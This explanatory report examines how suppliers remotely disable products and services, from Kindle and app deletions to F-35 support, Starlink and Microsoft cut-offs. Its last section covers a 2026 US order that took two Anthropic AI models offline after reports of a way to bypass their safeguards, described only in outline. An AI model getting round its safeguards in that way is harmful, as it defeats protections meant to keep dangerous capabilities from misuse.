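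Google heard about the malware on a Tuesday evening and removed the apps from the store within minutes, but clearing them from phones took longer. That Saturday, *An Update on Android Market Security* (Cannings, 2011) announced that Google was deleting the apps remotely and sending phones a new program, the "Android Market Security Tool March 2011", to undo the exploits. Affected users would get an email within 72 hours and another once the repair had worked.

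The second program mattered because deleting an app does not reverse what it has already done. Randy Abrams of the security company ESET told LinuxInsider that the kill switch could not undo other things the malware had done, such as downloading extra components. He also thought Google had given the malware plenty of time to steal information. Cannings believed the attackers had collected only codes identifying each phone and its version of Android, although they could have reached other data. He did not say how many phones Google had cleaned.

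### Apple's blocklist and its certificates

In August 2008, a month after Apple opened its App Store, its then chief executive, Steve Jobs, confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that the company had a similar capability. A developer had found that the iPhone could contact Apple's servers, check a list of banned apps and disable any that were installed. Jobs argued that Apple needed this in case it mistakenly let a malicious program into the store, and that it would be irresponsible not to have it. "Hopefully we never have to pull that lever," he said, as quoted in Consumerist's *Jobs Confirms iPhone 'Kill Switch'* (2008). Techdirt's *Is The iPhone App Kill Switch Really Such A Surprise?* (2008) instead attributed it to his wish to control everything.

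Apple can also stop apps by revoking a developer's certificate. This is a digital credential that Apple issues and the developer uses to sign apps so that an iPhone will run them. After Apple revokes it, the apps stay on the phone but will not open.

On 30 January 2019, Apple revoked the enterprise certificate that Facebook used to sign its internal apps. Apple provides these certificates so that an organisation can give private apps to its own staff, but Facebook had also used its certificate to distribute an app outside the App Store that tracked how people used their phones. It had been paying people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install the app. Revoking the certificate stopped every app signed with it, including those that employees used to test new software, check transport and order lunch, according to TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook’s Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy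 Violations* (2019). The ordinary Facebook app kept working for the public.

Apple said it had acted to protect users and their data. But Facebook had already ended the iPhone version of the programme, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Loses Apple Approval to Test Apps, Use Tools on IPhones* (2019), so the revocation looks at least partly like a punishment, which is what TidBITS called it. Facebook objected that participants had agreed to take part, that fewer than 5 per cent were teenagers, and that the teenagers had signed parental consent forms. But it had little leverage, and Will Strafach, a security researcher, told Bloomberg that the company had "no clear or easy solution to fall back on". Facebook negotiated, and by 1 February Apple had restored its access and the internal apps were working again.

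A revocation may not take effect at once. iPhones of the mid-2010s checked an app's certificate with an Apple server when someone first opened the app, then stored the result for three to seven days. If the phone could not reach the server, it let the app run. Macs make a similar check, and in November 2020 an outage of the service prevented people around the world from opening apps, although Apple had revoked nothing. OSnews reports that Apple promised afterwards to let Mac users turn the check off but had not done so four years later.

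Certificates can also stop an app from working while it is still on sale. Tsai, a blog on Apple software, collected reports from 2020 about a developer whose apps Apple had blocked from launching, though customers could still buy them in the App Store.

### TikTok left the stores but stayed on phones

Delisting means removing an app from a store without removing the copies already installed. Apple and Google delisted TikTok in the United States on the night of 18 January 2025, as a law took effect that banned the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Both companies could disable installed apps, but they left existing copies of TikTok alone.

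Apple set out the consequences of the U.S. TikTok ban in a support document, reproduced in iClarified's *Apple Confirms TikTok Ban in the U.S. With New Support Document* (2025). Apple would withdraw support for TikTok but leave it on American customers' phones. Customers could not download the app again after deleting it, move it to a new phone, update it or buy anything inside it. Apple warned that without updates some functions might eventually stop working. TikTok was one of eleven ByteDance apps on Apple's list.

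TikTok also stopped working that night, but because TikTok itself had suspended the service, according to MacRumors' *Apple Removes TikTok From App Store on iPhones and iPads* (2025). Axios' *TikTok goes dark and disappears from app stores* (2025) reported that TikTok's 170 million users began seeing a message that its services were temporarily unavailable. TikTok is a hosted service as well as an app, so its owner could turn it off without changing anything on users' phones. The next day TikTok was working again on phones that already had it, though Apple still had not put it back in the store (MacRumors, 2025).

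While TikTok was off the U.S. app stores, sellers on eBay offered iPhone 14s with the app installed for $3,000 to $3,500, when the phones normally cost $300 to $500, as Entrepreneur's *You Can Download TikTok Again Through U.S. App Stores* reported. Those were asking prices, and the phones may not have sold for that much. Apple and Google relisted the app on 13 February. *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores* (Allyn, 2025) noted that this also let TikTok resume sending bug fixes and security updates. The app was off the stores for under four weeks, which is too short to show how badly an app degrades without updates.

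### Why people minded losing a book more than losing malware

The evidence about public reaction consists of press reports, blog comments and one lawsuit, so it is easy to overstate the contrast. Google did not get unanimous thanks. Under Cannings's 2011 post, some readers applauded and others approved with reservations. One wrote, "You have NO business deleting ANYTHING off my phone", and put Google and Amazon together as evil. Still, Amazon faced much more anger over far fewer devices. The three removals differed in several ways at once:

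| | Orwell books, 2009 | Oberheide's apps, 2010 | DroidDream, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Remove copies sold without permission | Clear up after a security demonstration | Stop malware from taking data |
| Notice | Emails that at first hid the reason | Notification on the phone | Public post, emails and notifications |
| Refund | Full price | Apps were free | None in Google's announcement |
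| User's own work | Notes separated from the text | Almost certainly none | None mentioned by Google |
| Prior terms | A "permanent copy" | Removal allowed | Removal allowed |

Amazon refunded everyone, but people were still furious. The refund did not put customers back where they had been, because the authorised edition cost several times more and at first there was no authorised Kindle edition of *Animal Farm*.

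Notice explains somewhat more, mainly because Amazon's was so evasive. Neither company asked permission, and Google's users learned of the deletions at about the time they happened. But Google published its reasons under an employee's name, whereas Amazon at first told Bruguier only of a "problem" and gave him the real reason almost a day later. He told Amazon that he was "especially annoyed by your deceit". Better emails would have prevented that complaint, but he would still have objected to losing the book.

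The loss of Gawronski's notes made the case memorable and gave the lawyers a sympathetic client. It cannot have caused the original outcry, because customers were already protesting on 17 July, three days before his copy vanished. Neither Bruguier nor Charles Slater, another customer, claimed to have lost notes. Slater told reporters he had never imagined that Amazon could delete something he had already bought.

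Prior terms were probably not decisive, although Slater's surprise might suggest they were, since Google had disclosed its power and Amazon had not. They mattered in law, where the plaintiffs would have had a harder case without the words "permanent copy", but probably less to ordinary customers. Several people commenting on the DroidDream post were astonished to learn that Google could delete apps, and another reader had to tell them that it was in the licence agreement. They were uneasy about the power, but many still accepted this use of it.

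Purpose is the best of the five explanations, provided it means whom the removal was meant to benefit. Google removed DroidDream to benefit the phone's owner, who would have wanted it gone and might not have been able to remove all of it alone. Amazon removed *1984* from people who were in the middle of reading it, to benefit the rights holder and itself. The plaintiffs' lawyers accepted this distinction when they agreed to a settlement that lets Amazon delete harmful code.

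Google's removal of Oberheide's apps helps test this. Google had only a weak security reason for deleting them, so if people judged removals by the seriousness of the threat, this one should have drawn more criticism than the DroidDream removal. Some people objected on principle, but the reaction was much milder than to the Kindle deletions, probably because hardly anyone wanted to keep a fake *Twilight* preview.

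## Withholding software, data and parts: the F-35

In March 2025 a rumour spread that the United States could remotely switch off the F-35 stealth fighters it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon denied it, and no evidence of such a switch has emerged. But the denial covered only an active command, like the ones Google sent to delete apps. An F-35 also needs a steady supply of American software, data and parts, and the United States could disable an ally's fleet by withholding them. Specialists broadly agree on this, but not on how long it would take.

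### The rumour and the denials

The United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it from 3 to 11 March 2025, according to CSIS's *Can Ukraine Fight Without U.S. Aid?* The suspension made other Europeans wonder what Washington might withhold from them. Claims that the F-35 had a hidden off switch were already old by then. People on X claimed that the jet's eight million lines of code hid a back door, and within days newspapers in Belgium, Germany and Britain were asking whether it was true.

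On 5 March Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said, "We have no indication that this is possible." Two days later the Swiss defence ministry went further, stating that nobody could block its jets by interfering with their electronics and that Switzerland could use them to defend itself without anyone's consent. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, then emailed journalists citing both customers' statements (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2025, *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*).

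The F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon body that oversees contracts, deliveries and upkeep for every country that flies the jet, issued the official denial on 18 March. "There is no kill switch," it said, according to a news report on Lockheed Martin's website. Lockheed shared the denial on X and added that the F-35 protects allies' sovereignty, according to *The F-35 stealth fighter does not have a remote kill switch* (2025).

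The denial is probably true. The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025) notes that the jet's logistics network does not connect to its flight controls, and a hidden command would endanger America's own F-35s if an enemy found it. Still, everyone who issued a denial had an interest in the jet's reputation. Customers also cannot easily check, because US policy forbids them to test the aircraft independently outside the continental United States.

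In the rest of its statement, the office promised all users "the full functionality and support they require". It had made the same promise to Trevithick and Rogoway eight days earlier, when they asked what procedures existed for disconnecting a country from the programme. The promise did not answer their question, which was closer to governments' worries than the idea of a kill switch was. When Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, questioned buying the jet, he was worried about American limits on "use, maintenance, components" and did not mention a kill switch.

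### What customers depend on

#### The logistics network

F-35 squadrons manage their jets with the Autonomic Logistics Information System, or ALIS. It has servers at three levels: the squadron, the country and a central hub at Lockheed's site in Fort Worth, Texas. The squadron's servers diagnose faults, order parts, track the remaining life of critical engine components and work out how much damage to a jet's skin has weakened its stealth. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E, 2024) found that these functions work fully only when the levels can exchange data. ALIS's cloud-based successor, ODIN, keeps the same three levels. At the time of that report, squadrons were receiving ODIN hardware that still ran ALIS software.

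A country that lost its connection to the hub would keep its own servers, so its jets could still fly. Early versions of ALIS, the F-35's logistics system, allowed no human override, and Defense One (2015) argued that a fighter should be able to take off "without calling Texas first". The programme office replied that it had corrected the lack of an override.

People usually say that a squadron can manage alone for 30 days. The National Interest's *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War* attributes the figure to the programme office, which claimed that a jet could fly for at least that long without connecting. Press reports copied to the forum DefenceTalk suggest that 30 days is how long a squadron can store its data before uploading it. After that, maintainers would keep records by hand, "just as older jets do", so the figure does not mean that the jets would have to stop flying after 30 days.

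Testers tried something similar in August 2023, when they turned off a squadron's unclassified ALIS server and maintained four F-35As using only rugged laptops. The test lasted six flying days, and synchronizing the records afterwards took three more. The unit had prepared for the test, and its maintainers found Lockheed's instructions useful but incomplete. The test was harsher than a real cut-off in that an ally would probably keep its squadron servers, but it was much milder in other ways because six days is too short for a shortage of parts to matter. DOT&E asked for more testing.

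#### Mission data files

A mission data file contains the threat and target information that an F-35 loads to recognise and avoid enemy systems. The defence writer Bill Sweetman calls it the F-35's "electronic battle manual". When the jet's sensors pick up a radar signal, its computers compare it with the file. The file also helps plot the route on which enemy defences are least likely to detect the jet.

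The United States controls where F-35 mission data is programmed and tested. Sweetman describes a team of 90 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, in a laboratory named for Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. A US Air Force unit does this work for customers including Norway, Italy, Japan and Poland, which pay the full cost.

If the updates stopped, a jet could presumably keep using its last file, which would describe the enemy as of the day it was made. In peacetime that might be good enough for months. In a war, Sweetman says, updates are "rapid and frequent". The War Zone describes a case in which an F-35 flagged an object, troops updated the data and loaded it back into the jet, and NATO aircraft could then identify and locate the object. A country without access to the laboratory would have trouble doing this, and its pilots would be in more danger each time the enemy changed something.

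#### Software updates

Lockheed also writes the software that runs the jet itself. Losing updates to that software would probably do the least harm in the short run, because they arrive so slowly. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* found that the programme delivered no new combat capability in the 2025 fiscal year. One software version, due in March 2023, was still not in service in September 2025. American F-35s nevertheless flew missions over Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026).

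Owners of the newest jets are more exposed to a cutoff. These jets have upgraded computers, and the programme could deliver them only by writing a reduced version of the software with some combat functions disabled. A customer cut off before the full version arrived would be left with the reduced one.

#### Parts and depot repair

Lockheed and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney hold key data rights, which give them substantial control over how customers maintain the jet. Spare parts circulate between user countries. Many of the boxes containing critical electronics are sealed for export-control reasons, and customers have to send them to designated facilities for repair. The stealth coating also needs special equipment. When a sealed box fails, a country without access to those facilities has to use a spare or take one from another jet.

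How soon this would affect the country's jets depends on how many spare parts it has, and F-35 parts are scarce even with full American support. Chomsky, in *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025*, reports that only 24.6 per cent of the fleet was fully mission capable in fiscal 2025, down from 38.1 per cent in 2021, and cites parts shortages, software and corrosion as causes. "Fully mission capable" means able to fly every type of F-35 mission, so many of the other jets could still fly some.

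#### Weapons and communications

If the United States stopped supplying missiles, a customer could still fire the ones it had stockpiled. The United States could, however, immediately block the customer's access to US satellite communications networks. It also keeps custody of the nuclear bombs that some NATO allies' F-35s would carry, and would release them only shortly before an approved use.

These dependencies are not unique to the F-35. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the British think tank RUSI, argued that if a country also relies on the United States for targeting, long-range communications and munitions, the jet's data and logistics network "isn't your main problem".

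### If support stopped today

Suppose a European air force with 30 F-35s lost all American support this morning.

On the first day of a cutoff, nearly every jet that could fly the day before can still fly. The pilots still have their software, their latest mission data and whatever weapons are in store. The country loses any nuclear role, perhaps its satellite links, and access to anything it owns that is in the United States, such as a component in for repair. It also can't get jets it has paid for but not received. Turkey lost its F-35s this way in 2019, when the United States expelled it from the programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles.

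Over the first weeks, faults accumulate. Mechanics use up the spares and then strip parts from one jet to repair another, which keeps some jets flying by grounding others. At around 30 days, the squadron may have to start tracking maintenance by hand. Engine parts are a particular worry because someone has to decide without American help whether a component is safe for another flight. The commander can keep the fleet usable for longer by flying less, but pilots then get less practice. A country at war does not have that choice, and its mission data may already be out of date.

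After a year without support, the fleet would be smaller and easier to shoot down, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much smaller. Trevithick and Rogoway expect a fleet without support to "quickly start to become unusable". The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) predicts "a gradual erosion of capability". Neither gives a timeline, and no real case exists to test them against, because Turkey lost its jets before they were delivered. The rate of decline would depend on the country's stock of spares, how often parts fail and how much the jets fly.

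Trevithick and Rogoway seem closer to the truth about parts, given how much trouble the fleet has even when the supply chain is working. A peacetime air force that flew sparingly could probably still fly a few jets after a year without new parts. One fighting a war might run short within weeks, though both estimates are guesses.

### The jammers on Ukraine's F-16s

The closest case to an actual cut-off involved the F-16, an older American fighter that several European countries had given to Ukraine. Ukraine's F-16s carry a pod called the AN/ALQ-131, which jams Russian radars with radio signals. When the Russians change frequencies, someone has to reprogram the pod.

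In 2024 the US Air Force's 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron took on that job. The Americans did not own this version of the system, so the squadron's engineers spent two weeks learning how it worked, using data from Denmark and Norway. They then developed and tested the new programming at a partner country's laboratory, according to the Air Force's own account (Aronson, *Dominate the spectrum*). The squadron was to keep reprogramming the system using feedback from Ukrainian pilots.

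In early March 2025, Forbes reported that the Trump administration had stopped support for Ukraine's F-16s. RBC-Ukraine's *US partially stops support for F-16 fighters in Ukraine* (2025) repeated the story on 9 March, and it soon spread. One headline, *United States announced termination of support for Ukrainian F-16s*, claimed there had been an official announcement, although the article cited only the Forbes analyst David Axe. Zona Militar more carefully wrote that the government "would have suspended" support, "possibly" as part of the wider suspension of intelligence sharing.

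The claim rests on one article, and later coverage added no official confirmation. It is plausible because the United States had suspended other aid that week. But Forbes was predicting harm when it wrote that the pods' programming "could become obsolete in a short time". These reports did not describe a pod that had failed or a jet that could not fly. Ukraine also had a partial substitute in the French Mirage 2000, whose jammers the United States does not program, though it had only a handful of these jets.

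If the jamming support stopped and resumed with the rest of the aid, the gap was about eight days. Jennings reported in *Ukraine conflict* that on 2 May the State Department approved a $310.5 million package of training and support for Ukraine's F-16s. Zadorozhnyy (2025) reported in *US confirms sending decommissioned F-16s to Ukraine for spare parts support* that the US Air Force had also been sending Ukraine retired F-16s to strip for parts. That November, Euromaidan Press' *Will Trump stop Ukraine's F-16s from jamming Russian radars?* still described reprogramming as the American squadron's job, "unless something has changed recently". Any interruption in March did not ground the F-16s for long. RUSI's *Four Years On* lists them among the jets that routinely attack Russian targets with glide bombs, some of them American.

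### Why withdrawal is hard to prove and hard to bypass

Withholding updates or parts is much harder to detect than sending an active command. When Amazon deleted *1984*, customers saw the book disappear and demanded an explanation. Outsiders still cannot say for certain whether the United States stopped updating Ukraine's jammers. F-35 parts are often late, so an air force that has waited three extra months for one cannot easily tell whether the delay is deliberate. A supplier could move a customer down the queue and blame the shortage.

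A supplier that wants to deny it is withholding deliveries can only slow them partially, because nobody would believe it was a coincidence if they all stopped on the same day. A partial slowdown leaves the customer with more working jets than a full cutoff would, and more time to negotiate or build up stocks.

Withdrawing support is harder to bypass than a shutdown command because there is no lock to break. The men who stole the Ukrainian harvesters had one lock to defeat and could hire someone to try. An air force that lost F-35 support would have to replace what was withheld by making precision parts, repairing sealed electronics and collecting intelligence on enemy radars.

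Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested in February 2026 that owners could remove the maker's software restrictions. "Just like your iPhone, you can jailbreak an F-35," he said, but he declined to explain how. The Aviationist questioned this because military aircraft normally accept only software that carries the maker's digital signature. An outsider would need the signing keys and the tools for building and testing new versions. The F-35's design is classified, so the article reasons from standard practice. Even if Tuinman is right, a jailbroken jet would still need new threat data and engine parts.

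His other argument, that an F-35 without updates is still better than other types of fighter, was stronger. It may well be true for some time, as long as the aircraft can still fly.

### Whether partners could retaliate

Tuinman also argued that the Americans depend on their partners. He called the F-35 "truly a shared product" and said that the United States needs the engines Rolls-Royce makes in Britain, according to TechSpot. He overstated that dependence, since the American company Pratt & Whitney makes the main engine for every version of the jet. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* quotes Lockheed's count of 1,450 suppliers in the United States and 80 in 11 other countries. A few of those 80 might make something hard to replace, and a partner that withheld it could slow American production and repairs.

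Turkey's expulsion is the best test of this leverage. The United States removed Turkish companies from the supply chain even though they had been major F-35 subcontractors for years. But Turkey was isolated, and other partners supported the decision. Several European countries acting together would be harder to replace. Insinna (2019), in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t*, used Pentagon documents to report that two partners had also threatened to leave because of the programme's problems, but both stayed.

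The risk to exports is probably a stronger restraint. Lockheed expects about 600 F-35s to be based in Europe by 2035, and a cut-off would give every future buyer a reason to look elsewhere. In March 2025, when nobody had cut off any F-35s, Portugal and Canada were reconsidering their purchases, though mainly because of President Trump's wider treatment of allies. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, told the German newspaper Bild that Germany might consider cancelling its order if the United States restricted Germany's F-35s as it had Ukraine's F-16s.

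Countries that already depend on the jet are less able to threaten to buy elsewhere. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without it. In a serious enough quarrel, an American government might accept losing future sales, especially if the customer could not leave quickly. The fear of losing sales also protects customers better against an open cut-off than a slow one, because other buyers may never learn that a late shipment was deliberate.

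## Cutting off hosted services

A hosted service runs on the supplier's computers, so a company that loses access has nothing left to run, whereas an air force that loses American support still has its jets. This makes ending access the easiest kind of remote disablement, and usually the easiest to reverse. In 2025 and 2026, a war-crimes prosecutor lost his email, an Indian oil company lost its office software, and everyone using two of Anthropic's AI models lost access to them in a single evening. The arguments about these cases are mostly over who decided to end access, and nobody disputes that the suppliers were able to do it.

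### One user, one organisation or a whole country

When someone opens a hosted mailbox, the laptop sends a name and password to the supplier's server. The server checks that the account is active and covered by a paid licence, then issues a token, a temporary digital pass that the laptop presents with each later request. Tokens typically last about an hour, after which the server checks again. To lock the person out, an administrator disables the account and the server stops issuing tokens. Nobody has to send the laptop a command. The laptop may still hold some old messages, but it cannot send or receive new ones.

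Either the supplier or the customer's own IT staff can disable a single account. The locked-out user sees much the same thing in both cases, so it is hard to establish afterwards who disabled it.

A supplier can cut off a whole organisation by suspending the master account that all of its users' accounts belong to. This locks out the organisation's IT staff along with everyone else.

Cutting off a country is cruder, because a supplier has no list of the people in it and has to rely on billing addresses or the location of internet connections. In October 2019 Adobe announced that it would shut off its hosted products in Venezuela to comply with a US executive order. The order froze the property of Venezuela's government, but Adobe's decision applied to every customer in the country. After talks with the US government, Adobe obtained a licence and restored the service within weeks. In *When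 Governments Pull the Plug*, the law professor Christakis (2025) recounts this and calls it a "suspend-first, license-later" pattern.

### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes. American companies may not provide services to someone under such sanctions. Violators face up to twenty years in prison or a $1 million fine, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

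In May AP reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had "cancelled Khan's email address" and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. British banks had also blocked his accounts. De Martin (2025) reproduces AP's wording on the email cancellation in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*.

Microsoft (2025) responded that it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had at no point ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

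AP and Microsoft could both be right, because AP was describing one user and Microsoft was describing the organisation, and a supplier can disable a mailbox without suspending the customer. But Microsoft did not say in its statement who had disconnected Khan.

Microsoft gave its clearest public answer in February 2026, when Hugh Milward, a vice-president, told British MPs that "it was the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He compared the court to Parliament, whose own digital service decides whether an MP's email works. Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in that answer and asked the committee to correct the record. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a news report, suggests that the company returned to its 2025 wording about having been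 in contact with the court throughout, but still maintained that the court decides which users have access.

Who cut off the service may matter less than it seems. If the court's staff did it, they did it because their supplier could not lawfully serve the prosecutor. The US government, which was neither the supplier nor the customer, made the decision that led to the cutoff.

The court as a whole kept working. By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven of its officials, and staff were backing up evidence in case Microsoft stopped serving the court. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told JusticeInfo that investigations had slowed at first but not stopped. He expected sanctions on the whole institution to "bring things to a halt".

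In August 2026 the US Treasury added the president of the International Criminal Court, Tomoko Akane, to its sanctions list (OFAC, *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation*, 2026). On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court itself. According to Quell's *‘Piece by piece’* (2026), the measures cut the court off from American banks, technology companies and dollars, and gave American businesses six months to wind up their dealings with it. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke of "crippling its ability to operate against us".

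The Treasury made an exception for software the same day, issuing a licence with no end date that lets American IT companies keep supplying, developing and maintaining business software for the court. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported this on 26 October, and Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) relayed it. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it also relayed a US State Department comment that sanctions often include exemptions when these suit American interests. If the report is right, the court can keep its American software as long as the Treasury leaves the licence in place.

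ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court in September, before the court-wide sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), which attributed such departures to fear of American sanctions. The court had announced in 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with German software, but ProcoliX's departure suggests that a European supplier may be no safer than an American one if it also fears sanctions.

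### Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025, two months after the row over Khan's email, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state company Rosneft holds 49.13 per cent. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams messaging and the rest of its office software.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had given no notice and arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. India's government said it does not recognise unilateral sanctions. Microsoft restored all the services just before a scheduled hearing. It said only that it was talking to the European Union about "service continuity" for Nayara.

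No order from Brussels has come to light. Christakis explains that listing a company under these sanctions bars people and firms in the EU from providing it with "economic resources", which can include services under the European Commission's guidance. Microsoft is American, but some of its European subsidiaries, staff and data centres were probably involved in serving Nayara. His explanation is that a multinational in that position is safest if it suspends service first and works out afterwards what the law allows.

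That seems the best reading of the limited evidence. If it is right, the EU created the legal risk and Microsoft decided how to respond. The quick reversal suggests that Microsoft had gone further than it needed to, although the EU may have given it a private assurance. The lawsuit probably also contributed to the reversal.

The outage's effects are hard to separate from those of the sanctions. The suspension clearly disrupted Nayara's daily work, but shipping companies and insurers were backing away from the company at the same time, and it reportedly cut refining. The sanctions would have caused both of those problems even if Nayara's email had worked.

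Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian parent, fared worse than Nayara. In April 2022, after the United States and Britain sanctioned the parent, other banks blocked Amsterdam Trade Bank's accounts and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it. It went bankrupt even though the EU had not sanctioned it and it could pay its debts. Restoring access to a hosted service takes little effort, but it may come too late to save the customer.

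### An Israeli military unit

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off services to part of the Israeli military, although no government sanctions required it to. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that the military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use. After a review, the company disabled a set of subscriptions belonging to one unit of Israel's defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services.

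Brad Smith explained the reasoning to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith). He wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. Its reviewers did not open the ministry's files, because the company promises customers privacy, and worked instead from Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents. They found support in these records for parts of the Guardian's story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper for drawing on sources that Microsoft could not reach. A supplier that does not look at what its customers store may need outside reporting to learn that a customer is breaking its rules.

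Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the rest of the ministry kept its services. An Israeli official told reporters that the decision would not harm the military's operations. This is plausible, because the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The cut-off came about seven weeks after the article. Microsoft stopped its own product from storing the calls, but it probably did not stop the surveillance.

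### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, depends on the vendor's network as a hosted service does, even though the customer owns the dish. The dish works only if the network recognises it and offers coverage where it is, so SpaceX can refuse service to one dish or to every dish in an area.

Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink soon after the Russian invasion of February 2022, and people often confuse two stories from that year. In the first, Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn on coverage near the Crimean coast, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson soon corrected this, because coverage there had not been on and so Musk had not disabled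 a working service.

The second story, if true, describes an actual shutdown. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Staff reportedly deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Soldiers lost contact with one another, surveillance drones went dark and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the story inaccurate but did not say which part. In both stories Musk made the decision himself, without an order from a government.

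By 2026 Ukraine wanted SpaceX to cut off Russian troops, who had acquired Starlink terminals through intermediaries and were mounting some on attack drones. SpaceX could not simply turn off service along the front line, because Ukrainian units were using the same kind of dishes in the same places.

The solution was a registration scheme under which, from early February 2026, only terminals on an approved list would work in Ukraine. Civilians registered theirs with the government, and military units used a separate channel. On 5 February the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the Russian terminals were blocked. Some Ukrainian soldiers also lost their connection, because many units used terminals that volunteers had bought and nobody had registered yet. Russians looked for Ukrainians who would register terminals for them, and Ukrainian officials said the Russians were pressing the families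 of prisoners of war to do it.

SpaceX blocked every terminal that was not on a list of approved users, which temporarily cut off some users on Ukraine's side. If it had used a list of banned terminals instead, it would have missed the Russian ones it didn't know about. Ukraine's government decided who was on the approved list and SpaceX enforced it, so this is the only case here in which the supplier and the government of the affected country wanted the same thing.

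### Anthropic's two models

The US government's letter arrived three days after Fable 5 went on public sale, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Mythos 5, a more capable version, was open only to selected customers because of fears about its hacking abilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

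It reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), timestamped 10:36 that night, reported the company's announcement that both models were offline. Google had needed days to clear the DroidDream malware from phones, but Anthropic did not have to reach any customer's device.

#### Who lost access

The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Americans also lost access to the models, because Anthropic had only a few hours to comply and no list like the one Ukraine's government had helped SpaceX compile.

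Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model was only three days old, so that figure must mostly be people who could have used it. Surely far fewer relied on it, and those who did could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect.

The withdrawal also covered copies of the models hosted by cloud partners, at least at Amazon. Anthropic's announcement mentioned only "all our customers", but the notice AWS sent that evening covered all Bedrock users. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), Amazon had itself prompted the order by giving the administration a report on how to get round the safeguards. It then had to withdraw the models from its own customers.

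#### Who decided

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic complied but objected publicly. The letter named the models and the people to exclude, whereas Microsoft had to work out for itself what European sanctions meant for Nayara.

Anthropic chose to cut off everybody, but it is hard to see what else it could have done that evening. Leaving the models on for customers who merely said they were American would have risked breaching export law.

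The government's reasons are less clear. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics and described the bypass of Fable 5 as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. RANE described a more alarming technique that unlocked Mythos 5 and made the White House fear that China would gain access. The two accounts differ on which model was at issue, and the government did not publish its letter.

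The likely legal tool was a licence requirement imposed by letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Using one against every foreigner was unprecedented. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for vetting advanced models before release. Just Security also noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

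Both models were back on 1 July. The shutdown was broad enough to give American customers as much reason to complain as foreign ones, but that may not be true next time. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig). A developer with reliable checks could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. Because American customers would keep their access, an American government would find such an order politically easier to give.

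## Attackers, insiders and undisclosed access

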